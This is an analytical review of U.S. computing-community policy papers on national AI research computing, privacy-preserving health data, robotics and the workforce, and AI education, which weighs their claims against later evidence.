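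The CCC white paper *A National Discovery Cloud* (Foster, Lopresti and colleagues, 2021) was more specific, proposing a national service with large reference datasets, computing and storage, tools for building shared services, links to automated laboratories, and training. Other advocates wanted a "national research cloud" of AI supercomputers so that academics could compete with Google and Facebook. Foster and colleagues agreed that researchers needed those machines, but argued that the country needed more than "enabling big computations by a few."

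The papers left open whether the government should build its own computing centers or buy computing time from commercial providers. Commercial clouds are efficient, but they hide the hardware from users, which would shut out researchers who study it. The papers also raised the concern that giving many more people access to large machines would increase energy use.

Congress had already ordered a plan for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which was similar to the Discovery Cloud, in a 2020 law, so the basic idea predated the Discovery Cloud paper. But according to Wright (2021), in *Third National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force Meeting*, the task force that wrote the plan invited Foster to present the paper. In a joint response, the CCC and two partners also advised the government to put computers near the data because the data would stay spread across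 the country.

The NAIRR Task Force published the plan in January 2023 as *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*. It put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computing, data and other resources. It said the NAIRR should provide both capacity and capability. Gropp and colleagues had used the same terms, though these are standard in supercomputing.

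In its budget request for fiscal year 2023, NSF proposed a "National Discovery Cloud (NDC) for Climate," which applied the Discovery Cloud idea only to climate research. The matching name suggests that the paper influenced NSF, and it is better evidence than CRA gave for its claims about earlier papers. NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2024) offered $500,000 a year for up to five years to an organization that would coordinate the work, which NSF planned to continue in 2025.

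### From pilot to permanent program

The NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024, with computing and other resources from agencies and companies. That May, AI researchers and computing specialists met at an NSF workshop and found much the same shortages as in 2020. Gil and Jha (2024), in *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources*, explain that usability matters so much because AI researchers work toward one conference deadline after another, and a shared machine with a queue may not be free in time. Many groups therefore buy their own computers, which graduate students spend time repairing. To use a national machine, researchers also have to write a proposal that predicts their results, which is difficult for exploratory work.

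The pilot was due to end in January 2026 (Government Executive, 2026), but NSF is making the NAIRR permanent. In September 2026, NSF announced an operations center to run a single portal, coordinate the providers and train users. NSF said the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects and had over 25 private partners.

The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the new center with a grant of $35 million over five years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). That is $7 million a year, compared with the task force's estimate of $55 million to $65 million for operations. The grant pays for coordination and support, so it addresses usability more directly than the shortage of machines. In August 2026, NSF announced a separate $100 million program of state and regional computing hubs. These sums are far below the scale of the 2023 plan, though they don't show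 the NAIRR's full size because companies and other agencies also contribute resources.

The larger federal effort is now the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The executive order, published in the Federal Register, requires the Energy Department to combine the resources it uses for the mission into one secure platform and makes the president's science adviser responsible for coordinating the participating agencies. This partly addresses Gropp and colleagues' complaint about poor coordination. The mission had 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

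The money may come partly at the expense of other research. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the government made this pledge while total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

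### Volunteers

Some of the data that science needs comes from the public. Shanley, Fortson and colleagues (2021), in *Imagine All the People*, wanted AI to handle routine cases and pass uncertain ones to volunteers, whose answers would then improve the AI. In Stall Catchers, an Alzheimer's project, AI picks out blood vessels in brain images and volunteers analyze them. The paper says that more than 30,000 people had examined 2.5 million vessels, ten times faster than laboratory technicians and with better data, but one of its authors leads the institute behind the project, so the assessment is not independent. The paper asked for research money and for faster approval of federal projects that collect information from the public, since approval could take a year. After a 2025 workshop, many of the same authors wrote *Grand Challenges for the Convergence of Computational and Citizen Science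 Research* (Fortson, Shanley and colleagues, 2026), which proposes language models as coaches for volunteers but warns that fake media and deliberately corrupted data are growing threats. It also found that the projects still lack common standards and steady funding.

### Patient records

Hospitals have enormous amounts of data, but researchers can't easily use it. *Enabling the AI Revolution in Healthcare* (Singh, Siek and colleagues, 2025) calls the lack of a comprehensive, accessible and representative dataset "the greatest obstacle to creating revolutionary AI systems for medicine." One person's records may be split among a doctor, a radiology center and a vaccination site, and for business reasons, hospitals hesitate to share them.

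The paper compares two existing collections of health data. Cosmos, owned by the records company Epic, covers 277 million patients from nearly 1,600 hospitals and 36,000 clinics, but researchers outside the participating health systems can't use it. All of Us, a program of the National Institutes of Health, is open to researchers who complete training, but has only nearly one million participants. The difference in size matters most for rare conditions. If a combination of illnesses affects one person in 100,000, All of Us would contain about 10 cases and Cosmos about 2,770.

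Singh and colleagues want the federal government to pay for secure repositories of anonymized medical records, and to require hospitals and medical-records companies to share data or reward them for doing so. Researchers anywhere could then apply for access after completing training. TEFCA, a federal framework for exchanging records, lets providers share data about a particular patient, but the government would have to extend it to cover AI training. Singh and colleagues also ask for research on common data formats, privacy, fairness and patients' control over their data.

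Even pooled clinical records would contain little about social conditions, to which the paper attributes 80 percent of health outcomes. Singh and colleagues ask for research on adding data about these conditions, but the additional data would make the repository more intrusive as well as more useful.

### One query, three designs

The paper describes several ways to protect privacy. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many patients on two particular drugs later went to the hospital with internal bleeding, and three hospitals have 12, 7 and 5 such patients.

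With **de-identified central records**, the approach All of Us uses, each hospital removes names and other identifying details and sends its records to one database. The researcher completes training, registers the project, searches the records and finds 24 patients. The researcher can then examine the patients' doses and other illnesses, or train a model on their records. This is the most flexible design, but it lets researchers see the most about each patient.

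With **audited queries**, as in the English system OpenSAFELY, the records stay where they are. The system logs the researcher's query so that others can later check who asked what, then runs it on the records and returns the total or a tightly limited set of data. Common formats matter more here because a researcher who can't browse the records may not notice that one hospital uses a different code for bleeding.

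With **computation on encrypted data**, nobody needs to see another hospital's count at all. In fully homomorphic encryption, a computer adds up encrypted numbers that it can't read, and only the holder of the key can decrypt the total. Secure multiparty computation can do the same job by splitting numbers. Each hospital divides its count into three random-looking shares that add up to the count, keeps one, and sends the others away:

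| Hospital | Its count | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 40 | −35 | 7 |
| B | 7 | −10 | 22 | −5 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 9 | −7 |
| **Total** | **24** | **33** | **−4** | **−5** |

Each hospital announces only the total of the shares it holds. Those totals, 33, −4 and −5, add up to 24, but no hospital learns another's count. Real systems draw the shares from a much larger range. Training a large AI model this way is much slower and more complicated than counting. One of the paper's authors works for the MPC Alliance, a trade group that promotes multiparty computation, but the paper presents the technique only as an option that needs more research.

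Encryption protects the records during the calculation, but the answer can still reveal information about individuals. If a researcher asks for the total again, leaving out everyone born on a certain day, and it drops from 24 to 23, the difference is one person. Both of the more restrictive designs therefore need limits on which questions people may ask.

Re-identification is a greater danger in a central database. Singh and colleagues say that people who train AI must not have access to information that could identify a patient, and propose separating identifying details from the records. This may not meet their own standard, because an age, a town and a rare disease can together point to one person, and All of Us includes genomes, which are almost always unique. Training and registration discourage misuse but don't make it impossible. Separating identifying details also conflicts with the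 paper's main aim, because joining a person's scattered records requires some way to tell that they belong to the same person.

The paper says care providers should be responsible for asking patients for consent and explaining how they would use the data. Patients could allow some uses, such as a clinical trial, and refuse others. The paper asks for research on how to do this, and on "unlearning," which would remove a person's data from a model already trained on it. It doesn't explain how a dataset can remain representative if many people refuse, especially if they differ from those who agree.

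### Is data the greatest obstacle?

Recent results in diagnosis suggest that the national repository Singh and colleagues wanted may not be necessary. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right 83 percent of the time on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent. Microsoft achieved these results without a national repository.

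However, the cases were simulated, and the study did not measure whether anyone's health improved. A real patient may forget a symptom, describe it badly or refuse a test. Singh and colleagues also had more than diagnosis in mind. To learn which treatment works best for people with an unusual combination of illnesses, researchers need data on what happened to many such people, which published cases can't provide. Hospitals would also need good records to check whether a system like MAI-DxO helps their own patients.

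The "greatest obstacle" claim is therefore too broad for diagnosis but more convincing for personalized treatment. Getting doctors and patients to accept the systems may be just as hard as building them. According to the Computing Community Consortium, when the federal health department sought advice on clinical AI in early 2026, it asked, among other things, how to foster public trust.

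## What did the papers say about work, skills and training?

One Quadrennial Paper from 2020 and three from 2025 discuss work and training. All four call for public funding for education. The 2020 paper presents robots as a source of jobs, while the 2025 papers also include plans for people who would lose their jobs to machines.

### Robots and jobs

Christensen, Gini and colleagues (2020), in *Robotics Enabling the Workforce*, argued that robots complement workers, because people and robots can do more together than either can alone. They noted that robot sales and employment had both risen over the previous ten years, with manufacturing adding close to 1.1 million jobs, and wrote that every new manufacturing job generates 2.3 more in the surrounding communities. If robots make American workers productive enough to offset their higher wages, factories could return to the US and bring those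 other jobs with them.

The correlation can't establish that robots create jobs. The decade began just after a deep recession, and in a recovery companies both hire people and buy equipment because they have more orders. National totals can't show how many jobs there would have been without the robots.

The 2.3 figure comes from *Make It in America*, a 2011 book by Andrew Liveris, then chief executive of Dow Chemical. It describes manufacturing jobs in general, not jobs that involve robots. By the same reasoning, if a robot replaces a factory worker, the community could lose other jobs as well.

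A much better test, *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), had appeared in April 2020. It compared US commuting zones, which are local labor markets. It calculated each zone's exposure to robots from how quickly robots spread in each of 19 industries and what share of the zone's workers had been in those industries beforehand. In an invented example, carmakers add 10 robots per thousand workers. A town with 30 percent of its workers in car plants then has an exposure of 3 robots per thousand workers, and a town with 5 percent has an exposure of 0.5. If robots create jobs on balance, employment should grow faster in the first town.

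Acemoglu and Restrepo measured the spread of robots using data from European countries that were ahead of the US in robotics. This kept purely American events, such as a labor dispute in one industry, from distorting the result. They found that the zones more exposed to robots did worse between 1990 and 2007.

| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | In a commuting zone | Nationally |
|---|---|---|
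| Share of the population with a job | −0.39 percentage points | −0.2 percentage points |
| Wages | −0.77% | −0.42% |
| Jobs lost per robot | About 6 | About 3.3 |

The national losses are smaller because the rest of the country gains from cheaper goods and higher profits, though that estimate relies on a model of trade between the zones. The exposed zones had not been declining before 1990, and the car industry alone does not explain the result. Construction, retail and personal services also lost jobs, as one would expect if the initial job losses reduced local spending.

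The study covers industrial robots that welded, painted and packed before 2008, so it doesn't rule out better results from newer robots designed to work beside people. But it is far stronger evidence than a correlation between two rising trends, and Christensen and colleagues did not mention the study.

Their case for training is more convincing than their case that robots add jobs. They acknowledged that most of the decade's new jobs needed little skill, while better-paid ones stayed open because too few people had the training. They asked for investment in five areas:

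- **Basic research**, through seven federal agencies.
- **Technology development**, including grants to small companies and help for recent graduates who want to start one.
- **Education from kindergarten through college**, with robotics taught to all students during the school day instead of in clubs and summer camps.
- **Lifelong learning**, so that adults can train for new kinds of work.
- **Policy**, because companies had deployed some American drones and self-driving vehicles abroad first, for lack of consistent rules at home.

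Federal support then weakened. According to a robotics roadmap from the Computing Community Consortium (2024), the government ended the National Robotics Initiative, and the congressional robotics caucus had been inactive since May 2019.

### Training people to work with robots

*Imperative for Educating the Next Generation Robotics Technology Workforce* (Yanco, Jenkins and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the 2020 paper, expanded that paper's few sentences on education into a fuller plan. Robotics clubs reach few students because they often cost money and meet after school, yet a simple robot can cost as little as a graphing calculator. The paper called for robotics in the regular curriculum and training for teachers.

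For older students and adults, they proposed national training centers, which existing institutions could host. Manufacturers already ran paid training programs, but mostly near their own plants, so people elsewhere never heard of the jobs. High schools and community colleges would share robotics labs, and universities with expertise would share course materials on subjects such as repairing robots and programming factory controls. Companies would provide apprenticeships and internships.

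The most important addition is a national program to retrain workers whose jobs robots are likely to take, with financial incentives and flexible hours. The paper gives little evidence for it. It cites a World Economic Forum estimate that more than half of the world's workers might need new skills by 2025. Although the paper came out in January 2025, it doesn't discuss whether that forecast had come true, or whether earlier retraining programs helped people find work.

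Some evidence suggests that early exposure to robotics creates interest. *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (October 2026) credits school competitions with much of the demand that led the University of Michigan to create a robotics major, which attracted more than 100 students in its first year. However, students who enter competitions may already like robots, so compulsory lessons might have a weaker effect. The paper also concludes that the US still lacks the trained workforce to rely mainly on robots built at home.

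### AI skills outside computing

In *Empowering the Future Workforce*, Amini, Korth and colleagues (2025) expected AI to create new professions and cause "widespread job displacement." Their main remedy was AI literacy, which means knowing enough about what AI can and cannot do to use it and judge its output.

They described several barriers. Most AI teaching takes place in computing departments, although AI will affect people in every field. The technology is expensive: one estimate put the cost of creating GPT-4 at $41 million to $78 million. A college doesn't have to build its own model, but it does have to pay for access to the best ones or for computers to run free ones. AI also spreads faster than schools can change their courses. ChatGPT had an estimated 123 million monthly users within three months, while personal computers took 20 years to reach half of US users. (The two figures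 measure different things, but the contrast in speed is real.)

Mistakes and misuse are further obstacles. An AI-written article accused the basketball player Klay Thompson of vandalizing houses after the system misread posts saying he was "shooting bricks," slang for missing shots. Companies also worry that private information they type into a system could leak. But people can now give a computer instructions in ordinary language, so workers who never learned to program can use AI.

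The evidence that employers' needs are changing comes largely from PwC, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI. In its survey of 4,702 chief executives, 70 percent said AI would significantly change how their companies create value within three years. The survey also found that 45 percent thought their company would not survive ten years on its current path, but that figure concerns business in general and not only AI. PwC also analyzed more than half a billion job advertisements and found that the skills employers asked for had changed more in occupations more exposed to AI.

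That analysis compares 2019 with 2023, but ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so much of the change probably had other causes, including the pandemic. Job advertisements also show what employers request, which may differ from what the job requires. Even a perfect measure of how skill requirements are changing would not show that a course can teach those skills, or that people who take the course get better jobs.

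The recommendations involve several groups:

| Who would act | What Amini and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|
| Government | Fund research on AI literacy and on people working with AI; open AI education funding to other disciplines; consider grants for community colleges, poorer school districts and small businesses; support training that isn't tied to one company's products |
| Colleges and other educators | Combine AI with other subjects; teach responsible use and skills that last |
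| Employers | Retrain staff continually instead of relying on hiring; include contractors and gig workers |
| Professional societies and AI companies | Help organizations share training and teaching materials |

In the papers, "X+AI" refers to courses that teach AI as part of another subject, X. A nursing course could use a system that warns of dangerous infections. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have such an infection, and the system detects 16 of them but also raises false alarms for 98 of the other 980. Only 16 of its 114 warnings, or 14 percent, are correct, and it misses four infected patients. Students would learn to check a warning before acting on it, and to examine a patient who looks ill even if the system raises no alarm. A general computing course might explain how to build the system without covering how a nurse should use it.

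Amini and colleagues also argue that durable skills, such as critical analysis, data literacy, experimental design and collaboration, have more long-term value than training in particular software. This makes sense when software changes every few months. A nurse can apply an understanding of false alarms to the next system even if knowing the old one's menus is no longer useful. But someone who needs a job now may need a specific qualification. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that roughly 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential or certification.

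The paper proposes no budget or target, such as a number of workers to train or a rise in their earnings, so officials could act on a tiny scale and still say they had followed every recommendation. Its list of barriers also omits a shortage of teachers. In a survey of large computing departments that Cowit and colleagues describe, 95 percent of respondents called the lack of available faculty the top obstacle to offering more AI courses. Only 56 of the 149 departments answered, and those with a shortage may have been more likely to reply. But if computing departments can't find enough people to teach AI, nursing and history departments will probably struggle too.

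### Keeping students in research

*Reversing the Computing Research Workforce Shortfall* (Hambrusch, Pollock and colleagues, 2025) is about a much smaller group, American students who might earn a doctorate in computing. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of domestic students who earned a bachelor's degree in computing each year rose by more than 65,000, almost a threefold increase. The number who earned a PhD each year rose by 433, an increase of about 50%.

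The authors blame the timing of recruitment. Many students take a summer internship after their third year of college, and it often leads to a job offer before they have considered graduate school. Existing federal programs offer summer research, mentoring and fellowships, but they tend to reach students who already want a research career.

The proposed National Computing Research Workforce Fellowship would recruit students during their third year, before that internship. They would do research with a mentor until they graduated and get help applying to PhD programs. Those admitted would receive tuition, a stipend and research expenses, along with internships at government laboratories, agencies or companies. Hambrusch and colleagues also argue for the fellowship on security grounds, since US citizens can more easily get clearance for sensitive government work.

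The plan is more specific than most in the series, and it intervenes at a sensible moment. But the paper supports its account of that moment with its authors' experience of "thousands of students," not with data on how many would have chosen a PhD. It doesn't give a cost or a number of fellows. Slow growth in doctorates also doesn't prove a shortage by itself, because most of the additional graduates may have wanted jobs in industry from the start, and the paper doesn't estimate how many researchers the country needs.

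### When companies stop hiring beginners

Economists affiliated with the Census Bureau used administrative records to compare graduates before and after the release of ChatGPT, dividing college majors into ten groups by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed group, the chance of having a job soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings fell by 13 percent (*Graduating into Disruption*, 2026). Computer science is among the most exposed majors. About half of the lost earnings came from lower pay within the industries these graduates usually enter, and the rest from graduates taking work in lower-paying industries such as restaurants and retail (Palmer, *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, 2026).

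Weaker offers from industry could be good news for Hambrusch and colleagues, because a PhD becomes more attractive. But they are a problem for anyone who expects technical education to protect workers, since computer science students learn more about AI than almost anyone and were among those who lost the most.

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that promotes worker training, estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below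 its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy overall.

The researchers name AI only as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have reduced hiring. The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would otherwise have continued. RAISE US also has an interest in the subject. It started with more than $500 million for education and training, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*.

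Other economists have found no general rise in unemployment. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined national household survey data through August 2026. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result did not change when they included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

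These findings are compatible. A computer science graduate who waits tables counts as employed, so earnings can fall without unemployment rising. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison also combines graduates of all majors. If the ten groups in the Census study are about equal in size, a 5-point fall in one would change the overall rate by only half a point, which a survey could easily miss. The damage therefore seems real but limited to certain fields, and AI is probably part of the cause.

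If so, retraining addresses only part of the problem. Amini and colleagues ask employers to retrain their workers, which doesn't help people who haven't been hired. Beginners need a first job and the experience it provides, so the apprenticeships and internships that Yanco and colleagues propose are more relevant to them than another course, but these programs still depend on companies wanting beginners. Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser whom Irwin and Brown quote, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

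Retraining matters more for people already in declining occupations. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 11 million US workers may need to change jobs over the next decade, and that only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million because nobody knows how quickly employers will automate.

### Federal policy since January 2025

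The main federal measure on AI education is an executive order, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (White House, 2025), which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025. The order created a task force that, according to the White House's *AI education* page, is running a Presidential AI Challenge for young people and arranging partnerships with companies and other organizations to supply teaching materials for schools. The order also covers teacher training and apprenticeships, according to AGORA's summary, *Advancing AI Education for American Youth EO*.

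Yanco and colleagues had asked for some of the same measures for robotics: teacher training, apprenticeships and partnerships with industry. The reasoning is also similar, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presents early training as a way to maintain American dominance in AI. There is no evidence that the papers influenced the order, and these ideas are common in education policy.

The order concentrates on schools, whereas Amini and colleagues focused mostly on colleges and working adults. It also draws on existing grant programs, as Route Fifty reported in *Trump unveils sweeping order to bring AI into US education* (2025), so AI training has to compete with whatever those grants already supported. Congress has since cut NSF's education budget. RAISE US is working mainly with states and large employers, beginning in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, instead of waiting for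 the federal program that the papers proposed.
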